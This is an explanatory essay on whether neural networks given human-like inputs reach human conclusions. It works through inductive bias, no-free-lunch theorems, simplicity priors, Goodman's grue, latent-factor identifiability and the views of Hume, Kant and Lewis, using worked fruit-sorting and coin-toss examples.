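# Can neural networks reach human conclusions from human inputs? Shared experience and shared structure

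## What would it mean for a machine and a person to have the same input and the same conclusion?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks can label photographs, transcribe speech, steer robots and hold conversations, most of which only people could do until recently. Philosophers have long argued about how much of a person's picture of the world comes from experience and how much the person brings to it. Researchers can test part of that argument by trying to give a network the input that a person gets and checking whether it forms the same categories, relates things in the same way and identifies the same causes.

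Many people in machine learning expect a neural network given human inputs to reach human conclusions. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, traces this expectation to the argument that networks now do tasks that only people could do, that people do those tasks using concepts, and that a network that does them must therefore have developed the same concepts. Freiesleben doubts that this follows. One difficulty is that "same input" can mean several things, and so can "same conclusion", even if a conclusion is simply whatever a learner says, predicts or does in response to an input.

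### How a neural network learns

A network consists of many simple units joined by connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* describes input units that receive the data, output units that hold the result, and hidden units in between. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that measures its strength. A receiving unit multiplies the activity of each sending unit by the weight of the connection between them and adds up the products. It usually then applies a simple rule, such as staying at zero unless the sum reaches a threshold.

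Suppose a unit has two inputs, one for how red a fruit is and one for how round, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A red apple might score 0.9 for redness and 0.8 for roundness, and a green pear 0.1 and 0.2. If the weight on redness is 2 and the weight on roundness is 0, the sum is 1.8 for the apple and 0.2 for the pear. If the weights are swapped, the sums are 1.6 and 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the unit is active for the apple and inactive for the pear under either setting.

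A network's weights start at random values, and a training program adjusts them. The program presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer. Backpropagation is the most widely used procedure for calculating these changes. After many thousands of rounds, the network may give the desired output for every example in its training set. The chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, depend on a number called the random seed. Two runs with different seeds may therefore finish with different weights, and one network might rely on redness while the other relies on roundness.

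The aim is for a learner to fit its training examples and also to generalise, which means drawing conclusions about cases outside its training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English from texts paired with their phonetic transcriptions, and then did fairly well on new texts. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data. Freiesleben includes two design choices in this bias, the starting weights and the architecture (the number of units and layers and how they connect).

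A learner's bias on one task can also come from what it learned on another. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) compared image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the same networks at their random starting weights. The trained networks were markedly more likely to match unfamiliar images by shape. This matters for any comparison with people, who bring earlier experience to every task.

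A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in the hidden units of a network or in a brain. Structure is how a learner's representations are organised: which are near each other, which form groups, and which are linked as cause and effect. Comparing two structures requires special measures because the fortieth hidden unit of one network has no particular counterpart in another network or in a brain.

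### Senses of "same input"

In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) points out that people who glance at a square tile from different sides of a table all call it square, although each has a different lopsided four-sided image on the retina. The tile is part of the distal world, the objects and events outside a learner. The image is a proximal stimulus, which is what reaches a learner's sensors from those objects. Two learners could also receive the same proximal stimulus from different objects, since a small tile close by and a large one farther off can cast the same image.

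Two sensors may pass on different signals even when they receive the same light. Quine imagines two men, one with normal sight and one who cannot tell red from green, who both learn the word "red" in the ordinary way: other people approve when they say it while looking at something red and disapprove otherwise. Both become fairly good at applying the word to red things. The man with normal sight relies on the distinctive effect of red light on his retina. The colour-blind man has had to learn elaborate combinations of intensity, saturation, shape and setting that include fire, sunsets and boiled lobsters but exclude grass and unboiled lobsters. The distal world and the light are the same for both men, but the encoding, which is the signal the sensor passes on, differs.

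The order of the input also matters, because each example adjusts weights that all the earlier examples have already shaped. Two networks can receive the same million pictures in the same order, but no two people have ever had input matched this closely.

What a learner takes from a set of pictures also depends on the task, meaning what earns approval or, for a network, what counts as the desired output. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes two small networks whose training images followed the same specifications. One was trained to name the images by shape and the other by colour. Afterwards, the shape-trained network's filters, the small grids of weights that scan an image for simple patterns, looked the same across the red, green and blue channels, while the colour-trained network's filters varied from channel to channel. Because the labels differed,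 the networks were not drawing different lessons from the same data. But the comparison does show that "they saw the same kind of pictures" is a weak description of what two learners had in common.

A robot at the table beside a person shares the distal world with that person, or at least the part in view of both. They do not share the proximal stimulus, because the robot's camera is not where the person's eyes are. An engineer could move the camera to where an eye had just been and catch nearly the same light, but the encoding would still differ, because the camera's chip would turn that light into a grid of numbers and the retina would turn it into nerve signals. The only examples they share come from the time since the robot arrived. Before that, the person learned from decades of other tiles and tables, and the robot from whatever its makers trained it on. They share a task only if somebody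 arranges one, say by correcting both of them whenever they misapply the word "square", and even then the person has other purposes that nobody in the room assigned.

Someone who reports that a robot and a person "had the same experience" has usually shown little more than that both were exposed to the same scene. Researchers can match two networks on one computer much more closely, giving them the same files, encoding, order and task, so that they differ only in their starting weights. Such a pair provides the cleanest test of what input alone can determine.

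Philosophers also disagree about which kind of sameness should count. Greimann (2005) contrasts Quine's "proximal view", on which sensory impressions determine what words mean, with the "distal view" that Donald Davidson proposed instead. Their disagreement rests on an older one about the given, meaning whatever experience is supposed to supply before the mind applies any concept.

### Three levels of agreement

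Suppose three learners get identical input in every one of these senses. They sort fruit, and the only fruit they ever see are red apples and green pears. One sorts by colour, calling red things apples and green things pears. The other two sort by shape. All three correctly name every fruit they have seen, so no test on those fruit could distinguish them.

Then somebody hands them a green apple. The colour sorter calls it a pear and the two shape sorters call it an apple. In the two-input unit, the green apple scores 0.1 for redness and 0.8 for roundness. The setting that weighs redness gives a sum of 0.2, well under the threshold, and the setting that weighs roundness gives 1.6. Both settings fitted the training data without error. This is underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one incompatible account. An ideal learner would have the same problem because, as Freiesleben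 notes, even the best possible predictor is defined only for inputs that have some probability of occurring, and in an orchard of red apples and green pears, a green apple has none.

Psychologists have used puzzles of this form for decades, and Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted them for machines in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. In their version, the learner is taught that a green diamond is a "dax" and a purple circle is a "fep", then has to name a green circle. They expected people to answer "fep", because people have a well-documented tendency to extend names by shape. The training examples favour neither answer, so a network's choice reveals its own bias.

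Real networks with similar accuracy can still differ in which features they prefer and how they classify altered images. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that image classifiers with different random seeds reached the same accuracy but varied in how strongly they preferred shape. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images and very different results on colour negatives of them. Those models are long out of date, but this kind of test is still used. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares nine versions of one image network with a human reference on pictures whose shape suggests one category and whose texture suggests another.

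These results also show that new cases vary in how much they differ from the training cases. A network's accuracy is normally measured on images that are outside its training set but resemble the images in it, as a fresh red apple resembles the earlier ones. Agreement with people is easy to get on such images. Freiesleben cites a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It would match human judgement on new photographs as long as the snow kept appearing behind the same animal.

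The two remaining learners both sort by shape and have agreed so far, but they work differently. Let shape be the fruit's height divided by its width. The rule learner stores only the rule that a fruit below 1.2 is an apple and a fruit above 1.2 is a pear. The memory learner stores the fruit themselves, apples at 0.9 and 1.0 and pears at 1.4 and 1.5, and gives each new fruit the name of the stored fruit closest to it in shape. Because 1.2 is halfway between the apple at 1.0 and the pear at 1.4, the two learners will give every possible fruit the same name, except for a tie at exactly 1.2. Asking them to name more fruit therefore won't distinguish them.

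More teaching will separate the two learners. If both are told that a tall fruit, at 1.3, is an apple, the memory learner stores it and its dividing line moves to 1.35, halfway to the nearest pear. A rule learner that shifts its threshold no further than it must might settle at 1.31. The memory learner would then call a fruit at 1.33 an apple, and the rule learner would call it a pear. Damage would also separate them. If the memory learner loses the pear at 1.4, its line moves, whereas the rule learner stores no individual pears and so can't be damaged in this way. Freiesleben includes a test of this sort in his definition of what it is for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's contribution to the model's predictions.

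The memory learner here compares only shape, to keep the example simple. The exemplar learners that Dasgupta and colleagues describe compare items on all their features, and such a learner would have no clear answer for the green apple, which matches the remembered apples in shape and the remembered pears in colour. To detect this habit from behaviour, the researchers trained a small text network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested it on reviews of one sentiment that contained the word "film". The network got 84 per cent of the test reviews right when the word had been absent from the training reviews, but 30.1 per cent when the word had appeared there only in reviews of the opposite sentiment. A learner with a minimal rule would have ignored the word, because sentiment alone was enough to sort every training example. Well-chosen behavioural tests can therefore give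 evidence about inner organisation, though this one required changing the training data.

Quine's two men are much like the two shape sorters. They use "red" in the same way, but each arrives at that use in a different private way. Quine thought this was normal among people who share a language. He compared them to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with the twigs arranged differently in each.

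Two learners that had the same input, in some stated sense, can agree on the cases they have met and still disagree on new ones. They can also agree on new cases without their representations having the same structure. The fruit sorters provide an example of each.

Adding a few green apples to the training set would force the colour sorter to change its method, and real experience is full of such counterexamples. A sceptic could therefore fairly object that the orchard example was contrived. But the objection doesn't apply to the pair who sort by shape, because more fruit of the familiar kinds would not make them any more alike internally. Examples about fruit also can't settle how often learners with rich experience end up agreeing on new cases or sharing the same structure.

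## Do the data alone settle what to conclude?

Adding green apples to the orchard forces the colour sorter to change its method, but does not determine the new one. Suppose fruit differ only in being red or green, round or long, and large or small, which makes eight kinds. A teacher names five of them. Red round fruit of both sizes are apples, green long fruit of both sizes are pears, and small green round fruit are apples. The shape sorter still calls every round fruit an apple. The colour sorter extends its old rule to call a fruit an apple if it is either red or both small and round. Both rules fit all five examples.

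### Eight ways to finish the list

The teacher has not named large green round fruit, large red long fruit or small red long fruit. Each kind could be an apple or a pear, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the list, all consistent with the five examples. The two sorters disagree about all three kinds. The table shows how many of the three each sorter would get right under each completion.

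| Large green round | Large red long | Small red long | Shape sorter: correct | Colour sorter: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | apple | apple | 1 | 2 |
| apple | apple | pear | 2 | 1 |
| apple | pear | apple | 2 | 1 |
| apple | pear | pear | 3 | 0 |
| pear | apple | apple | 0 | 3 |
| pear | apple | pear | 1 | 2 |
| pear | pear | apple | 1 | 2 |
| pear | pear | pear | 2 | 1 |

Each sorter scores 12 out of 24. Any other learner would score the same, because each unlabelled kind of fruit is an apple in four of the completions and a pear in the other four. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings still fit, and each label is correct for a given unlabelled input in 1/k of them. More examples reduce the number of labellings,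 but the shares stay equal for any input still unlabelled. If the teacher names seven of the eight kinds, two labellings remain, one with the last kind as an apple and the other with it as a pear.

This counting argument is the core of the no-free-lunch theorem. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, the first makes fewer errors outside its training set on as many problems as the second does. One example compares cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back data and keeping the best, with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst. Over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation does better as often as cross-validation does.

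The theorem scores each answer as right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that under other scoring rules, such as squared error, some learners have an advantage before seeing any data. If an apple is coded as 1 and a pear as 0, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time. A learner that picks 0 or 1 each time has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. The first learner scores better, even though its answers don't distinguish apples from pears.

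The table also gives every completion equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all completions are equally likely, the next fruit is a fifty-fifty guess however many fruit the learner has seen, so every method does equally badly. They accept a weaker claim, which needs no assumption about how likely each completion is. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In the fifth row of the table, for example, the shape sorter gets everything wrong and the colour sorter gets everything right.

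Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never claimed the world was like this. He uses the equal weighting as a tool for comparing methods. A method's success depends on how well its preferences match the problems it is used on, and knowing that real problems are not equally likely does not tell us which method matches them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he still needs to justify weighting problems at all. Both sides accept that a learner working only from data needs an inductive bias. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proved in 1980 that a learner without one can do no better than memorise its examples.

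So identical data alone can't make two learners agree about new cases. If they do agree, their biases must be alike, at least for those cases. A person and a network might still share a bias, and many researchers think they have found one that all successful learners share.

### A shared preference for simplicity

The shape sorter's rule is shorter than the colour sorter's patched one, and most people would trust the shorter rule more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this preference suits the real world and that neural networks share it. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. Among all strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 has a program 20 or more digits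 shorter than the string. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the labels shrank so much that chance could not plausibly have produced them.

They then looked for the same preference in the networks. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per entry, and trained an image network on these images. The images did not resemble photographs, yet the network predicted new rows well. In another, they gave number sequences to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.

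GPT-3 could have learned this tendency from its training text. To check, Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences with copies of an older model, GPT-2, that had random weights. Even these untrained networks produced repetitive sequences far more often than expected by chance. Both models are long obsolete, but the result for random weights is more about how such networks are built than what any one of them has learned.

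Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied problems much like the fruit list, in which a network assigns one of two labels to combinations of yes-or-no features. Complex labellings vastly outnumber simple ones, so a network that picked at random among those that fit the data would nearly always pick a complex one. They found that networks have a bias towards simple labellings that exactly offsets the greater number of complex ones. But the bias depends on the network's design. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), a survey of such results, reports that when Mingard and colleagues changed the settings to make the networks more chaotic, the bias weakened and the networks generalised less well.

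Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a preference of this sort a soft inductive bias. The learner can represent almost any rule, but it turns to complicated rules only when simple ones fail. His running example is a program that fits a curve with a long polynomial and pays a growing penalty for each higher power of x. If the points lie on a straight line, the program draws a straight line. If they don't, it can still bend the curve. Wilson supports the idea with a mathematical bound. Fix in advance a prior probability P(h) for every rule h, train on n examples, and choose a small probability δ of being wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

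error on new cases ≤ error on the training examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Suppose a rule fits 10,000 examples without error and δ is 0.01. If the rule had a prior probability of one in a thousand, its error rate on new cases is at most about 2.4 per cent. If the prior was one in 10¹⁰⁰, that limit rises to about 10.8 per cent. A learner that gives simple rules high priors therefore gets strong guarantees whenever a simple rule fits the data.

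This is probably the best argument for expecting a network and a person to reach the same conclusions. If the world is mostly simple and both learners look for the simplest account that fits, they ought to find the same one. But the bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) distinguishes three settings: a no-free-lunch world, where nothing is learnable; a regular world where new cases resemble the training examples; and a regular world where they do not. Regularity is enough to make learning possible in the second setting, but the first green apple in the orchard belonged to the third.

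Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical learning theory's results about simplicity concern the whole set of rules that a learner can choose from. If that set is small or inflexible enough, a rule that does well on the training examples will probably do about as well on similar new ones. Recent explanations of neural networks rely instead on the simplicity of the individual rule the network ends up with, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success. Wilson's bound doesn't obviously supply that connection because, as he says himself, it holds for any prior. A learner that gave its highest priors to long and peculiar rules would get the same guarantees whenever one of those rules fitted the data.

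### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a deeper form of this difficulty in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit this evidence perfectly. But the first pattern implies that an emerald first examined after that date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

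Which hypothesis takes fewer words to state depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" may seem artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

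Ebtekar and colleagues construct a numerical version. Take the numbers 0 to 18 and let arithmetic wrap around after 18, like hours on a clock. A hidden function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. The obvious function leaves every number alone, so it gives 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three observations, because the added product is zero at each of them, but it turns 0 into 9. Classical theory gives no reason to prefer either function. The obvious one belongs to a family of 361 straight-line formulas, and its rival belongs to a family of 361 cubic formulas that share the same two leading terms. Because the families are equally small, a learner that uses either has the same protection against being misled by chance. The cubic family seems rigged to people because of a bias they already have.

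Kolmogorov complexity measures programs instead of words, but it has the same problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as the data grow. For data of any given length, though, that amount can be large enough to reverse the ranking of hypotheses. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of priors can pass for a preference for simplicity in a language that gives short codes to the favoured hypotheses.

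A learner also cannot get its first bias from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as one example in a larger problem of guessing what the next one will be like, and the same counting argument applies there. They illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures that each inherit a fixed response to every input and die if they respond wrongly. If the starting population contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, then after three days all the survivors respond correctly to the three inputs they have met, but on the fourth day they survive at exactly the chance rate. Evolution can therefore select among biases only if some were more common than others to begin with.

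Their own solution is to prefer whatever is easiest to reach from the information already available, which makes simplicity relative to a starting point. They cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate an ideal learner of this sort. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more doubtful about equating networks with an ideal, and questions whether the simplicity preference that Mingard and colleagues measured can usefully stand in for a universal one. If a network's preference is particular to its design, researchers have to find out by experiment whether the network ranks hypotheses as a person does.

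### Why similarity needs weights

Perhaps a learner could do without rules and just group similar things, as the memory learner in the orchard did. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which he named for its implication that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

When sorting a red apple, a green apple and a green pear, we can treat any way of picking out none, some or all of them as a property. There are eight such properties. One picks out nothing, three pick out a single fruit, three pick out a pair, and one picks out all three. Every pair shares the property "is one of these three" and exactly one other. The apples share "is an apple", the green fruit share "is green", and the red apple and the green pear share "is either red or a pear". Since every pair has two properties in common, no two of the fruit are more alike than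 any other two. The same conclusion holds for n objects, where each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

Few people think that "either red or a pear" should count for as much as "green". But leaving it out, or counting it for less, means giving properties different weights. With a weight of 3 on being an apple, 1 on being green and 0 on being red or a pear, the two apples are the most alike. Swapping the first two weights makes the two green fruits the most alike. The shape sorter and the colour sorter differ in this way.

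A learner could break the tie by counting only differences in the few basic features that its senses or sensors measure, but the answer then depends on which features are basic. Suppose one sensor reports colour and another reports shape. A red round fruit differs from a green round fruit in one feature and from a green long fruit in two. Now replace the shape sensor with one that reports whether the fruit is "typical", meaning red and round or green and long. Colour and typicality together carry the same information as colour and shape, since either pair can be worked out from the other. But the red round fruit is now more similar to the green long fruit, from which it differs only in colour, than to the green round fruit, from which it differs in both colour and typicality.

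The encoding of an input can therefore work as an inductive bias. Two learners may receive the same information about every fruit and still disagree about which fruit are alike, because one learner's sensor provides a feature directly that the other learner has to calculate. Quine thought that people are born with a common set of weights on properties. A network's weights on properties come from its design, its encoding and its earlier training, and the mathematics doesn't require them to match a person's.

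### When predictions merge

All these examples involve limited data, and time would resolve some of them. Once Goodman's date passes, examining a new emerald will refute either the green hypothesis or the grue one. Other grue-like hypotheses with later dates will always remain, but a learner that takes them all seriously can gradually lose confidence in the whole family. We can reasonably hope that two learners with different initial biases will agree if they watch the same events for long enough.

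In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, seeing the same data will bring two learners' forecasts together. Their theorem concerns learners who assign probabilities to everything that might happen and revise them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis when it predicted the latest event better than its rivals did. The condition is that if one learner gives an event a probability above zero, so does the other. This includes events that concern an endless sequence as a whole, such as a coin's long-run share of heads being exactly one half. If the condition holds, each learner can be certain from the start that, as the data accumulate, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero.

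A coin makes this concrete. Statisticians often describe an opinion about a coin's bias with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which works much like a memory of a earlier heads and b earlier tails. After h heads in n tosses, a learner with that prior gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

The next table follows four learners who watch the same coin, which lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

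| Starting opinion | Before any toss | After 6 heads in 10 | After 6,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Beta(20, 2) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Beta(20,000, 2,000) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Certain that the coin is fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The learners with the Beta(1, 1) and Beta(20, 2) priors start far apart and still differ noticeably after ten tosses, but after 10,000 they agree to two decimal places. The learner with the Beta(20,000, 2,000) prior also satisfies the condition and will eventually agree with them, but after 10,000 tosses it is only where the Beta(20, 2) learner was after ten. The theorem guarantees eventual agreement but puts no limit on how long this takes, so two learners may disagree for longer than either of them will exist.

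The learner that is certain the coin is fair never comes to agree with the others. It gives zero probability to every other bias, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero because it only multiplies and rescales. If 10,000 tosses give 6,000 heads, the count is about 20 standard deviations above what a fair coin should produce, yet this learner has to regard it as an extraordinary fluke.

Neural networks don't usually learn by Bayes' rule, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A similar condition still matters, because a learner that cannot represent a hypothesis behaves as if it had given it a probability of zero. A colour-only learner whose camera records nothing about shape will never learn to sort fruit by shape, whatever its teacher shows it. The theorem also requires both learners to see the same events, which the person and the robot at the table only partly do.

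### Two sets of factors behind the same pictures

Merging is about forecasts. Two learners who have seen so many pictures of fruit that they assign the same probability to every picture that could come next might still disagree about what produces the pictures.

Let each picture depend on two hidden quantities, the fruit's size u and its brightness v. Researchers call such quantities latent factors, because they shape the data without appearing in it directly. Suppose each factor follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the two are independent, so that knowing the size says nothing about the brightness. Now define two other quantities:

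a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

A fruit with a high value of a is large and bright, and one with a high value of b is large and dim. Both a and b also have a variance of 1, because the variances of u and v add up to 2 and dividing by √2 halves the total. The covariance of a and b, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is zero because it is half the difference between the variances of u and v, which are equal. For quantities built from normal factors in this way, zero covariance means independence, so a and b are independent standard normal factors, like u and v.

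If someone plots many fruit with size along one axis and brightness along the other, the points form a round cloud that is densest at the centre. Using a and b instead rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same from any angle, so its shape doesn't favour either pair of axes, or any of the infinitely many pairs in between.

One learner could therefore store size and brightness while the other stores a and b. To produce or recognise a picture, the second learner recovers size as (a + b)/√2 and brightness as (a − b)/√2, then proceeds exactly as the first does. The two assign the same probability to every picture, so no number of pictures would show which learner had the right factors. The learners differ when asked to change one of their factors and leave the other alone. The first can make a fruit larger without altering its brightness, but if the second raises a by 1, size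 and brightness both rise by about 0.71. People can face a similar problem with causes, since different causal graphs can fit the same observations.

The learners in this example agree about which fruit are near each other, because turning the axes leaves every distance unchanged, but learners can disagree about that too. Suppose we divide the round cloud into thin rings and turn each ring by a different angle. Every point keeps its distance from the centre, so the cloud has the same distribution as before and its two coordinates are still independent. But points on different rings that were close together may now be far apart. A learner that used these new coordinates could make exactly the same predictions as the others with a very different internal arrangement of the fruit.

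A structure is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would single it out from all its rivals. Size and brightness are not identifiable from the pictures described so far. For simple mixtures, the bell curve is the reason. Suppose instead that size and brightness are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the plot is a square. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the square becomes a diamond, and a fruit at its right-hand corner can only be halfway up. Knowing a now gives information about b, so the two are no longer independent, and a learner that looks for independent factors can reject them. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the data are weighted sums of independent factors, and at most one factor is normal, then the factors are identifiable apart from their order, sign and scale.

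A camera, however, turns size and brightness into pixels in a complicated, nonlinear way, not as a weighted sum. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can take any form, there are always infinitely many sets of independent factors that account for the data. For example, a learner can stretch each side of the square unevenly until the evenly spread points follow a bell curve. This produces a round cloud, which the learner can rotate by any angle before undoing the stretching. The result is a new pair of independent, evenly spread factors, each of which mixes size with brightness.

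Francesco Locatello and colleagues brought this problem to neural networks in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Many researchers were then designing networks to discover separate factors, such as an object's colour, size and position, from unlabelled images alone. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without some bias in the network or the data. They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings often mattered more than the method, and without labels they found no reliable way to tell which networks had separated the factors well. The proof doesn't depend on the size or quality of these networks, which belong to an earlier generation.

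### Information that singles out the factors

Learners can solve this problem if they have information about how the pictures were produced or how they belong together. Suppose the pictures are dated and fruit vary more in size in autumn than in spring. Let the variance of size be 1 in spring and 4 in autumn, while the variance of brightness stays at 1. In spring the cloud is round, and the two learners still fit the data equally well. In autumn it is stretched along the size axis, and the covariance of a and b is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Size and brightness are independent in both seasons, but a and b are independent only in spring. A learner that looks for factors that stay independent all year will reject a and b.

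In 2019 Hyvärinen, Hiroaki Sasaki and Richard Turner proved a result of this kind for nonlinear mixtures. The learner must also observe something else, such as the time or a category label, and the distributions of the factors must change enough with it. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended the approach in 2020 to a widely used family of image-generating networks. Two seasons would not normally be enough for nonlinear data, but a more varied set of times, places or labels can be enough.

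Pairs of pictures can also help. Suppose a camera photographs the same fruit before and after a cloud covers the sun. Brightness changes but size doesn't, whereas a and b both change. If a learner assumes that few factors change from one moment to the next, such pairs are evidence for describing the pictures by size and brightness rather than by a and b. Locatello and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks could learn to separate factors from pairs of images that shared some factors, without being told which ones.

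Both remedies still need a bias. One learner has to look for factors that are independent within each season, and the other has to assume that most things stay the same from one moment to the next. A learner that ignores the pictures' dates gains nothing from the seasons. A person and a robot could spend a year together in the orchard and still learn different factors if only one of them treats the order of events as evidence.

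## What do philosophers say the mind adds to what the senses give?

Whether a learner treats the order of events as evidence depends on the learner as well as the events. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much the mind contributes to what people learn from experience, and cause and effect became their main example.

### Hume and Kant on cause

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that every simple idea copies something a person has perceived or felt. People have an idea of necessary connection, since they think that when one billiard ball strikes another, the second has to move. Hume looked for the perception that this idea copies. In a single collision he found that the balls touch and the second then moves, but he found no necessity. Watching a hundred similar collisions doesn't help, because each shows only what the first one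 showed. But the repetition changes the observer, who comes to expect the second ball to move whenever the first approaches it. Hume concluded that the idea of necessity copies this feeling of expectation, which people then attribute to the balls.

Hume also argued that reasoning could not justify the expectation. Logic doesn't rule out the second ball staying still, because that would involve no contradiction. Someone who says that nature will stay regular because it has been regular so far has assumed what they set out to prove. People form the habit anyway, and he thought animals do too.

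On Hume's account, two learners with the same history and the same tendency to form habits would expect the same things. His contemporary Thomas Reid objected that one event can regularly follow another without being caused by it. Day has always followed night, but nobody thinks that night causes day. A follower of Hume can reply that people draw on a wider set of regularities, including those that link day and night to the sun. Hume's account also depends on resemblance, and two learners may disagree about what resembles what. No two collisions are exactly alike, so a learner can form a habit only if it counts them as the same kind of event.

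In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant thought that Hume had taken for granted that people can perceive one event following another, and he asked what makes this possible. Someone looking over a house sees the roof, then the walls, then the door. Someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it higher up the river and then lower down. The perceptions come one after another in both cases, but only the ship seems to change. Perceiving an event therefore takes more than having one perception after another.

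Kant said the difference was in the order of the perceptions. The viewer could have started with the door of the house, but could not have seen the ship downstream before seeing it upstream. Nobody perceives time itself, so nobody can check the ship's positions against it. Kant concluded that treating the order as fixed means treating the later state as following from what came before according to a rule, which is what he meant by cause. He called cause a category, a concept that people need in order to experience objects at all and so cannot learn from experience. If he was right, nobody could first observe a succession of events, as Hume imagined, and only later acquire the idea of cause.

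P. F. Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), called Kant's argument "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". If the ship moves downstream and the light reaches the viewer normally, the viewer must see it upstream first and downstream second. But it doesn't follow that the ship had to move downstream. Kant's defenders answer that he needs only something, such as the current, to have fixed the order of the ship's positions, and that he never claimed the earlier position caused the later one.

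Even if this defence works, it doesn't show that two observers would agree about particular causes. Kant left the discovery of particular laws to experience. Two people with the same category of cause could watch the ship and agree that something moved it, but one might think it was the current and the other the wind.

### Lewis and Sellars on the given

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929), sharply distinguished the given from the concepts people apply to it. The given is the part of an experience that a person can't change by thinking about it differently. Lewis wrote that he could think of the fountain pen in his hand as a pen, a cylinder or a poor purchase, but it would look and feel the same. An infant could have much the same sensations without the concept of a pen.

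Lewis thought that people who share a concept share a pattern of relations. Suppose that ripe tomatoes look to Anna the way grass looks to Ben, and grass looks to her the way ripe tomatoes look to him, with all the other colours swapped to match. Both learned "red" from things like tomatoes and "green" from things like grass. They match the same paint samples and put orange between red and yellow. On Lewis's view, they have the same concept of red because red has the same place among the colours for both of them.

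Anna and Ben have different sensations but share a pattern of relations. Quine's two men, one of whom is colour-blind, differ in the pattern itself. They use "red" in much the same way, but the colour-blind man needs extra cues to separate samples that look plainly different to the other. By Lewis's standard, for a robot to share human colour concepts, its camera's numbers would have to stand in the right relations but would not have to resemble human sensations.

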